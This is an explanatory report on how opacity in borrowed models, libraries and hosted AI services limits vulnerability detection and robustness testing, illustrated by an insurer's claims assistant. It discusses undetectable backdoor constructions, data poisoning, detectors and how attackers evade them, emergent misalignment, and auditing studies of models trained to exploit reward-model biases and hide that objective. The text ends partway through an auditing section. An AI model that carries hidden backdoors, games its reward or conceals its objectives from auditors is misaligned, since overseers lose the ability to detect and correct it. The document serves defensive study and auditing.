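# How a lack of transparency in foundation models, libraries and cloud services hinders vulnerability detection and robustness assessment

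## What an organisation builds on and what it must know to test it

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many different tasks. Most organisations cannot afford to train one, so a bank, hospital or insurer that wants to use AI usually starts from a model someone else trained. It runs that model with software someone else wrote, or pays a provider to run it. This makes it a downstream organisation, meaning one that builds or runs a system out of other people's models, libraries and services. It often knows little about how these were made.

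That makes testing harder, because the organisation may not know which published flaws it has inherited, where to look for unpublished ones, or how well a good test score reflects performance in real use. NIST, the US standards institute, lists this problem as "Value Chain and Component Integration" among the generative AI risks in its 2024 guidance document AI 600-1. The entry covers datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries that nobody has vetted properly. Older software has this problem too, but NIST says generative AI makes it worse because the training data may be too large for people to check, and foundation models are so hard to train that many systems reuse the same few. When a system built from many such parts misbehaves, the fault may be hard to trace to any one of them. Errors in these parts can also affect whatever is built or tested with them. NIST's example is wrong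 labels in popular test datasets, which make the scores people use to choose a model unreliable.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), joined by cyber security agencies from seven other countries, tells organisations that they need "full visibility" of their AI systems and supply chain to manage the risk. An ordinary company can see much more of some parts of its system than others.

### A claims assistant made of borrowed parts

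Insurers are fairly typical buyers. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 of them in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though mostly as proofs of concept, and that they relied heavily on outside providers. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the results, 21% fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), while 27% use pre-trained models without fine-tuning them or linking them to company documents. A few chatbots that give customers information about claims are already in production.

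Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant. A customer uploads a repair invoice and photographs and describes what happened, and the assistant extracts the details and drafts a reply. It contains three parts that the insurer did not build.

- An open-weight model extracts dates, amounts and policy numbers. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are free to download. The insurer found it on a public hub, a website where anyone can publish models. A stranger had already fine-tuned it to handle scanned documents, and the insurer fine-tuned it again on past claims. To save memory the insurer also quantised it, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. That can change what the model does.
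- An open-source serving library loads those weights on the insurer's own machines and passes requests to the model. It needs other software packages in order to run (its dependencies), and those packages need further ones (transitive dependencies).
- A hosted model drafts letters about disputed claims. The insurer sends text over the internet to an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves a named model, and gets text back. It never has the weights, and the provider can change the model behind the address without notice.

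### Finding flaws and measuring robustness

The insurer has two testing jobs here, and they need different information.

Vulnerability detection is the search for flaws in a model, its code or its service that someone could exploit to cause harm. For flaws that are already public, this mostly means comparing an inventory of parts with published lists of vulnerabilities. The comparison takes little effort, but it misses flaws without warning when the inventory is incomplete or has the wrong version number. *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 software projects for building and running language models, including serving software. Only 300 had a fix available, and 8% of those fixes did not work.

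Flaws that nobody has published are not on any list, so someone has to find them by reading the code, attacking the model or examining its weights. The model from the hub could have a backdoor, for example, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present.

Robustness assessment measures how well the system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, altered or hostile. For the claims assistant, these could be blurred scans, an invoice layout new to the model, or a document with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. The result is normally a rate, such as the share of invoices the model handles correctly, measured separately for clean and blurred scans. This rate is easy to compute but harder to interpret. If the test questions were already in the training data (train-test overlap), the score may reflect memorisation. If a filter stopped the document with the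 hidden instruction before it reached the model, the test measured the filter rather than the model. A score from March is also of little use in June if the provider has since replaced the model.

The table sets out what the insurer would need to know about each part.

| Part | To match known flaws | To search for unknown flaws | To interpret a robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | The exact file and its format; the base model and every other model in its ancestry | The weights; the training data and who could alter it; any code packaged with the model | Overlap between test and training data; whether the tested copy has the same precision as the one in use |
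| Serving library | Name and version of the library and of every direct and transitive dependency | Source code, and evidence that the installed package came from that source | Engine settings, drivers and hardware |
| Hosted model | The model version behind the endpoint; the provider's own software and its patches | Access to more than outputs, or the results of the provider's internal tests | Filters before and after the model; dates of changes; overlap between test and training data |

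The hardware entry matters because serving engines translate a model's operations into instructions for particular hardware, and the way they do this can change the numerical results even when the weights stay the same (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*).

Given enough time, the insurer could fill in most of the library row by itself, but it can fill in hardly any of the hosted-model row without the provider's help. The model from the hub falls between the two, because the insurer has the file on its own disk but depends on strangers for the file's history.

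### Levels of access

The tests someone can run on a model depend on how much of it they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adopts three levels of access from software testing and lists the methods each allows.

With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs. This is enough to run test sets, write attacks by hand, or use a program to search for attacks by trial and error. The tester can also develop an attack on another model and try it on this one.

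Grey-box access adds some internal values, most often the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. These help an attacker's search considerably. A refusal looks the same from outside whether or not the model was close to complying, but the probabilities can show how close it was, so the search program can use them to choose which small changes to a prompt to pursue.

White-box access gives a tester full access to the model's weights and internal activity. The tester can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to guide an attack directly. Other attacks alter the model's internal activity instead of its input. The tester can also study which internal components produce a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dormant harmful ability comes back.

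Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for information that is not in the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Having the weights does not guarantee this access. The insurer has complete white-box access to the model from the hub but may have almost no outside-the-box access, so it can run any gradient-based attack but may not know what the stranger trained the model on. It has black-box access to the hosted model, or grey-box access if the provider returns probabilities.

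*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include black-box testing, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit, works whatever is inside the system, and reflects how the system behaves in practice. This seems right, and running a few thousand old claims through the hosted model is probably the most useful single test the insurer can do. But it can miss failures on inputs the insurer did not think of. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is not enough, because there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess which ones matter, and because black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures outside the usual test sets, including backdoors. A black-box tester also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. The two papers are compatible, since the first recommends black-box testing as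 a minimum.

A tester also needs more than access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats model access, information about the model and time as separate needs, and notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper combines access and information into three levels: AL1 (black-box access and minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access and substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). These levels were designed for specialists who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, whereas the insurer is a customer. It has as much time as it wants, at least until the provider retires the hosted model, but it lacks information.

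### Disclosure to the public, to customers and to auditors

A developer can be open with one audience and closed to another, so calling a developer transparent means little without specifying the audience. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets different disclosure requirements for different audiences. Since August 2025, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains, developers who release general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare documentation for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) and fuller technical documentation (Annex XI), which goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

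Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined this from the customer's side in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They write that customers get only high-level information, which is a strict subset of what the authorities can get. Yet a customer that builds a system the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that ranks job applicants, has to show that the finished system complies. With a closed model, the evidence comes largely from changing the input and observing the output, for example by deleting parts of a CV and seeing how the score changes. If the model were open, the customer could also analyse directly which features of the CV drove the score.

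The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, has a tick-box for each audience beside each item. The boxes for customers are ticked for the model's name, the names of any general-purpose models it derives from, and broad categories of training data. They are empty for the description of the training process, how the developer obtained and selected the data, and evidence of authenticity, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) or the address of the endpoint. The AI Office receives a figure for the model's size, and the other audiences receive a range. A provider may tell its customers more, but the insurer's table includes several facts that the form does not direct to an insurer.

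Auditors, meaning outside testers who work by agreement with the developer, might see things under a confidentiality agreement that the public and customers never will. In practice, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the developer decides how much access they get, and it is often only black-box access. The insurer then receives the auditor's conclusion without the evidence. That conclusion is worth little unless the insurer knows what the auditor could see, so Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state the access and methods behind them.

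### Four missing properties

Some of the facts are hard to establish even for a developer who wants to share them, so disclosure alone would not give testers everything they need to know. Cesarano and Monperrus name four properties that conventional software tools can largely provide but AI supply chains do not.

Verifiability means that anyone who uses a component can check independently that it is what its producer claims. With ordinary software, a user can sometimes rebuild the program from its source and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed file. This does not work for a trained model, because two runs of the same training procedure give different weights. The insurer can use a hash to confirm that its download matches the file on the hub, but it cannot confirm that the stranger trained the model as described.

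Versioning is the ability to pin a whole system to a known combination of parts and return to it later. The insurer can restore last month's prompts and serving library, but not last month's hosted model if the provider no longer serves it. Some links between parts also do not appear in any list of dependencies. For example, a prompt that the insurer tuned to one model's behaviour may work badly with the next.

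Observability means that a change in the system's behaviour shows up in its monitoring data, and that someone can attribute it to the part that changed. Conventional programs tend to crash when a part stops working with the rest, but the claims assistant would go on producing plausible letters. If the insurer updated the library, tightened a filter and edited a prompt in the same fortnight, and the letters then got worse, its dashboards would still show normal response times and no errors.

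The last property is traceability, the ability to list everything a component derives from and everything that derives from it. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it. If a similar problem were found in a text dataset, the insurer could not tell whether its claims model was affected.

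Cesarano and Monperrus base their argument for these gaps on how the technology works and on past incidents; they did not measure how often each gap causes harm. To measure scale, they assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects covering the whole path from data collection to serving. They included a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then resolved the dependencies with the standard package managers. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The total is about 392 million lines of code, of which 82.6 million belong to the chosen projects, so each line an operator selects brings in nearly four more. Well over half of the chosen code is shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, where one compromised component can affect every stage.

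The insurer's own total would be different. It does not train models from scratch, so it could drop a good part of the stack. But the count leaves out the transitive dependencies of C and C++ projects and anything that loads only at run time, such as graphics-card drivers, and the insurer's serving library may well need both. Lines of code are a crude measure of risk, since many will never run in a claims assistant, but the insurer needs the inventory before it can work out which ones do.

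## Hidden faults in pre-trained model weights

The insurer can read every weight of the claims model it took from the public hub. With the same access to ordinary software, a reviewer could read the code, work out what each part does and compare it with a specification. But a model file holds billions of numbers that produce behaviour only in combination, so no single number has a meaning a reviewer could check. There is also no specification of what the model should do with every possible invoice, and the difficulty of writing one is a main reason the insurer needs a trained model.

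Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways of tampering with a model. An attacker can put malicious code into the model's files, where malware scanners look for it, or train a hidden rule into the weights, where there is no code for a scanner to recognise.

Such rules have no fixed location. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 language models with known backdoors and deleted parts of them. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers, two of the main building blocks, cut the success of a backdoor that switches off refusals from about 21% to 10% or 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But a backdoor that turns the tone of replies strongly negative was spread at least as widely as general ability. After 90% of the weights were deleted, the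 models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, but this backdoor worked more often than before.

Researchers can see more when they already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the internal activity of models of two sizes into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next. The insurer would start without knowing what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

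### Backdoors that efficient testing cannot find

More testing would not reveal some backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. Using a secret key, the firm can change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The bank measures the model's accuracy on past applications and finds nothing wrong, because applications altered in this way almost never occur by chance.

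The paper's definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a model $h_n$, with a malicious one, which returns a model $\tilde{h}_n$ and a key. The key lets its holder turn any input into a nearby input on which $\tilde{h}_n$ gives the opposite answer. The number $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. A tester $A$ is any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. It can send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, and at the end it prints 1 if it judges the model to have a backdoor. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every such tester,

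$$\left| \Pr[A^{h_n}(1^n)=1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}_n}(1^n)=1] \right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The left side is the tester's advantage, meaning how much more often it flags one model than the other. The right side stands for a negligible quantity, which in cryptography means one that eventually shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. With a key of reasonable length, the tester does practically no better than random guessing.

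The proof uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one, even after seeing many genuine examples. The altered model treats part of every input as a message and part as a signature. It gives the answer the key holder wants if the signature is valid, and the original model's answer otherwise. To distinguish the two models, a tester would have to submit an input on which they differ, but any such input contains a valid signature, which the tester cannot feasibly forge.

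This works for any classifier and assumes only that signature schemes are secure, but it does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. The insurer therefore cannot reliably search its hosted model for such a fault, at least when the model sorts claims into accept and reject. It may still be able to find one in the model on its disk.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove a white-box result, for a much narrower class of models. Random Fourier features is a method that passes each input through a layer of cosine functions with random weights and then learns how to combine the results:

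$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\left(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\right)\right).$$

Training sets only the $w_i$. The $g_i$ come from a random number generator and do not change. A malicious trainer can run the prescribed algorithm on the customer's own data and tamper only with the generator, so that the $g_i$ look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding a secret vector to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the model's answer. Even with all the weights and training data, detecting the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which post-quantum encryption relies.

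### The obstacle to certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A buyer would like a certificate that a model has none. Suppose someone invents a training method whose models have none, and an efficient program that examines a finished model and certifies that it has none. A malicious trainer could still plant an undetectable backdoor in a model that appears to come from this method, so that every input has an adversarial example close by.

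The certifying program meets the definition of a tester. If it passes the robust model 99% of the time, it must pass the backdoored one at the same rate, to within a negligible difference, because the program could detect the backdoor from a larger gap. It can avoid certifying backdoored models only by rejecting nearly all robust ones too. The argument does not depend on the details of the training method, so a better method would not change the result.

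This conclusion applies only to certificates based on the finished model. A certificate could still be sound if it also relied on evidence about the training process, or if it covered the model together with a protective procedure around it. For programs that read the weights, the argument holds only for the kinds of model in which someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor.

### How far the proofs reach

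The proofs' cryptographic assumptions are the least doubtful, since much of the internet's security depends on them too. The proofs also assume a skilled and malicious trainer who can later get altered inputs to the model. For the insurer, that would mean a trainer colluding with some of its claimants. The proofs show that such a trainer could succeed, but not how many published models contain a backdoor.

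The white-box result is weaker than it first appears. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a more serious weakness in the Fourier-features version, where someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as good as the key holder's. Honest models of this type must be open to the same attack, since an attack that worked only on backdoored models would make the backdoor detectable. These models therefore lack robustness even without a backdoor.

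Bogdanov and colleagues give a construction without this weakness. It works for deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. The key holder can take any input and find a distant one that the model maps to almost the same output. Under standard assumptions, no one without the key can efficiently find a pair that close. The honest and backdoored models are also statistically close, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. However, few organisations download models that meet all three conditions.

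Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that the developer obfuscates every model before release, as an honest developer might to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation rewrites a model so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand its internal workings. The paper proves that, given a very strong form of obfuscation, a backdoor can hide in any such network from a tester who has all the weights. For language models, the paper also assumes a way to conceal a message in ordinary-looking writing, because text leaves less room than images for invisible changes. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Ordinary open-weight language models have not been obfuscated in this way, and Bogdanov and colleagues say that obfuscation of this strength is still far from practical.

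*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models with backdoors that no efficient tester can trigger, even with access to the weights. These backdoors are not fully undetectable, so a tester might notice something odd about the model but could not find out what the backdoor does.

Ordinary programmers can do some of this. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the 2022 construction with two standard numerical libraries. Their statistical tests detected no difference between clean and backdoored models, as the theory predicts. However, a handful of tests cannot confirm that every possible test would fail, and the researchers did not reproduce the hardness proof.

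So nobody has proved that a white-box search of a normally trained language model must fail. For black-box testing the proof is general.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One approach is to try to make the backdoor harmless without detecting it, since detection may be impossible. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

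They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results. Because $u$ is random, an error planted at one particular sum rarely affects the answer. The chance that any of the three calls goes wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to look for the faulty inputs.

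The method works because the answers to different sums are related in a known way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for prediction tasks in which the true answers lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple functions of yes/no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Because the assumption is about the task rather than the model, an attacker cannot break it, and the method needs only black-box access. They also show that some such assumption is necessary. The insurer might be able to use this method for a model that estimates repair costs, if cost is close to a linear function of parts and hours. Nobody knows such a formula for reading a scanned invoice or drafting a letter.

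Christiano and colleagues (2024) studied a related game in which the attacker chooses the task but not the input for which the defender must recover the true answer. They found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

The 2022 paper suggests two other defences. The first is to average the model's output over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which cancels any backdoor that relies on input changes smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The second is for the customer to demand proof that the training ran as agreed, with random numbers the trainer did not choose. This suits a customer who only rents computing power, but it is harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise. It does not help the insurer, because its model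 had already been trained when it began looking for one.

### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker can corrupt a model without training it, because developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents so that a model learns something harmful from them. Researchers used to describe the danger as the percentage of training data an attacker would have to poison. This made large models seem safer, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text to plant.

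Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack succeeds. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

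The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, regardless of the amount of clean data.

The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or larger models, since gibberish is easy to teach and the largest models in use have well over 13 billion parameters. Still, 250 extra web pages would not change a public summary that describes training data by broad category, such as the one the EU's AI Act requires.

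### What the 2026 detectors can find

Several new tools search finished models for backdoors. They need different kinds of access, and most look for a trigger that is a word or short phrase.

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training text. Given the right prompt, a poisoned model often reproduces fragments of the examples that poisoned it, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's attention and how much they narrow its possible outputs. Even an incomplete trigger is useful, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. The table gives the detection counts that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports for the scanner.

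The most successful method in *ToxScreen* is simpler. It inserts thousands of candidate words into test prompts, one at a time, and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, computes a statistic from the weights without running the model. *TokenScanner* (2026) does a related job for image generators. It checks adapters, the small add-on files that people share to give a generator a new style or subject.

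| Detector | What the tester needs | Result | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Model files | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models; no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Word search by Hughes and colleagues | A known behaviour to watch for and a list of candidate triggers | Ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | Language models, 1 to 70 billion parameters |
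| Khilar | Weights | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Two small language models |
| *TokenScanner* | The adapter | Found 96.55% of backdoors, with false alarms on 10.95% of clean adapters | Adapters for image generators |

These figures are encouraging but probably overstate the detectors' accuracy. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. *TokenScanner*'s false-alarm rate is known, and it matters most when backdoors are rare. If one adapter in a thousand had a backdoor, the tool would raise about 110 alarms per thousand adapters, and about one would be correct.

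The result of the word search depends on the candidate list. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random words and added the planted trigger to the list themselves, so they measured only whether the method can identify a trigger that is on the list. A real tester would not know whether the list included the trigger. The search also works poorly on models that are easy to manipulate anyway. On one safety classifier, 97% of the random words flipped the answer, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. The search needs only outputs, so the insurer could in principle run it on its hosted model, but testing 24,000 words on about 150 prompts each would take about 3.6 million requests.

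Detectors do worse when the trigger is a topic or a style. One backdoor in *ToxScreen* makes a model hostile towards a particular person whenever they come up, and no search for a special word would reveal it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step, but the later steps cannot rank a trigger that never appears in the samples. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one of several layers of defence.

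Attackers can also adapt. Khilar's method succeeded in all 14 cases before, but failed in all 16 against an attacker who knew which part of the model it examined and avoided leaving traces there. The trigger was still visible at individual points in the weights, but it no longer came top in the overall ranking.

Ordinary quality tests do little to reveal backdoors, since the backdoored models in *ToxScreen* scored on average within about 2.5% of clean ones on four standard benchmarks. Scores on one benchmark, which measures truthfulness, shifted by as much as 10% for some backdoors. But the researchers could see this only because they had trained a clean copy of each model for comparison, and the insurer has no such copy.

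### Why disclosing the training data is not enough

A developer could respond by publishing all the training data so that others can check it for poison. This would help, because testers could search the data directly for suspicious phrases, but they could still miss poisoned data that looks harmless.

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Screening the training data could catch insecure code, but it would not flag lists of ordinary numbers, and training on such lists can also pass on a hidden behaviour.

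A correct assessment of one dataset may not hold once a developer combines that dataset with others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared in a prompt, and never when it didn't.

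Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model to explain why clean data can strengthen a poison. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so either could explain the German, and training tends to link it to the task. The effect then stays hidden whenever the user asks about anything else. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so training links German to the name instead, and the name can appear in any prompt.

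The effect also appeared in an experiment without number lists or German, in which the suspect data showed a model gaming its grading criteria under instructions that asked for this. A model trained only on this data gave misaligned answers under those instructions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. The rate was 15.7% when such examples made up only a fifth of the training data and the rest were clean. The language models in these experiments had 4 or 8 billion parameters. The pattern has exceptions. With 100,000 poisoned lists, for example, the smaller model picked up German without any clean data.

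An auditor could run a sensible test by fine-tuning a model on the suspect lists, see no German and wrongly approve them. To be useful, disclosure would have to cover the whole training mixture. Even that would not reveal the Fourier-features backdoor, because the trainer uses the customer's own data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers.

### What a fine-tuned model inherits

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. If the insurer's past claims never contain the trigger, training on them neither rewards nor penalises the model's response to it, so a hidden rule can survive.

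Souly and colleagues measured how long a backdoor lasts. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They made several versions, mixing the poisoned examples into the data in different ways. Once the trigger worked nearly every time in all of them, they continued training on clean text only, for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, and they could not say why some versions lasted longer. This was continued general training rather than a company's fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on a few thousand claims would normally involve much less text, so the result gives little reason to expect that the insurer's own training would remove a backdoor.

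Safety training may not remove backdoors either, and Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds failed to do so. In theory the problem can be worse, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but further training does not change it at all. A customer would notice that training had no effect, but the researchers also observe that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive further training without this rewriting.

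Testing the base model before fine-tuning can miss a backdoor, because the trigger need not be in the input. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions recent work in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor. The insurer therefore needs to test the final model, after its own fine-tuning and quantisation. It also needs to know the model's lineage, because the model descends from a stranger's version of someone else's base model. If a researcher later reports a backdoor in that base model, the report will help the insurer only if it knows that its own model came from there.

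## How an auditor's access affects what is found

No efficient black-box test can find the cryptographic backdoors described above. For more ordinary faults, researchers have to find out by experiment how much the tester's access matters.

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because there are too many possible inputs to test. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues argue that each further kind of access adds something to an audit.

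- Next-word probabilities (grey-box access) make it easier to search for attacks, but the search may need many queries to estimate what a gradient would show directly.
- Weights and internal activity (white-box access) let testers find failures that people and black-box searches would probably miss, such as attack prompts that look like gibberish. They can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably doesn't.
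- Outside-the-box access includes training data, which helps auditors trace a fault to its source. The developer's code can save them weeks of work, and its own test results show them which tests would add something new.

This list comes from a survey of research on many models. Casper and colleagues did not give auditors different levels of access to the same model and compare the results.

### An auditing game with four teams

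*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared what auditors found with different levels of access. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective involved reward models, which are AI models that imitate human ratings. Developers train chatbots by reinforcing the replies that a reward model scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. In one, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there. In another, they penalise advice to see a doctor.

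The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described all 52 biases as real findings from an Oxford study. They then used example replies and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, and even new biases first described to it in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general habit of doing whatever reward models supposedly like. The researchers also trained it to conceal this when questioned.

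The teams knew none of this. To succeed, a team had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, one of the 52 biases, and identify more than 90% of the rest. Three teams received the weights and the training data. The data included 4.5 million text samples, about 450 of which were the made-up documents, and roughly 80,000 examples from later stages of training. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only query the model through an API.

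| Team | Access | Route to the hidden objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features and prefilled replies | 31 |
| 3 | Training data; had the weights but used only outputs | Prefilled replies and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Auditors work out what a feature means by reading the training samples that activate it most. A member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features responded. The samples that most activated one of these features were the made-up documents.

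Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviors. It then found a few training examples containing private planning notes that the researchers had left in by mistake. These gave the team the idea of questioning the model by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue. The team found more odd behaviors this way, and a prompt listing them activated a feature for reward-model biases.

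Team 3 agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. It prefilled replies with a planning note that ended "I should remember not to mention", and some continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when a search for a fictional person's name happened to turn up one of the documents.

Team 4 found less than 15% of the biases. It sometimes came close, as when it asked the model to rate its sycophancy (its tendency to please) from 1 to 10 and the average answer was 8.5. It could also have succeeded in principle, because the model would describe the Oxford study in detail if asked, but Team 4 never learned of the study. It also could not rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each habit into the model directly, which the other teams could check by looking for examples in the data.

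Marks and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from four teams that differed in size and background. The team without data was also the only one from outside Anthropic, so access was not the only difference. The data may also have made the game unrealistically easy, because some of it stated the secret outright, whereas a real objective might emerge from thousands of examples that never mention it.

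### A larger comparison that favours black-box tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then gave all 56 further training to stop the models disclosing these behaviours.

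The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations. In every configuration it could chat with the model and set the model's instructions, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

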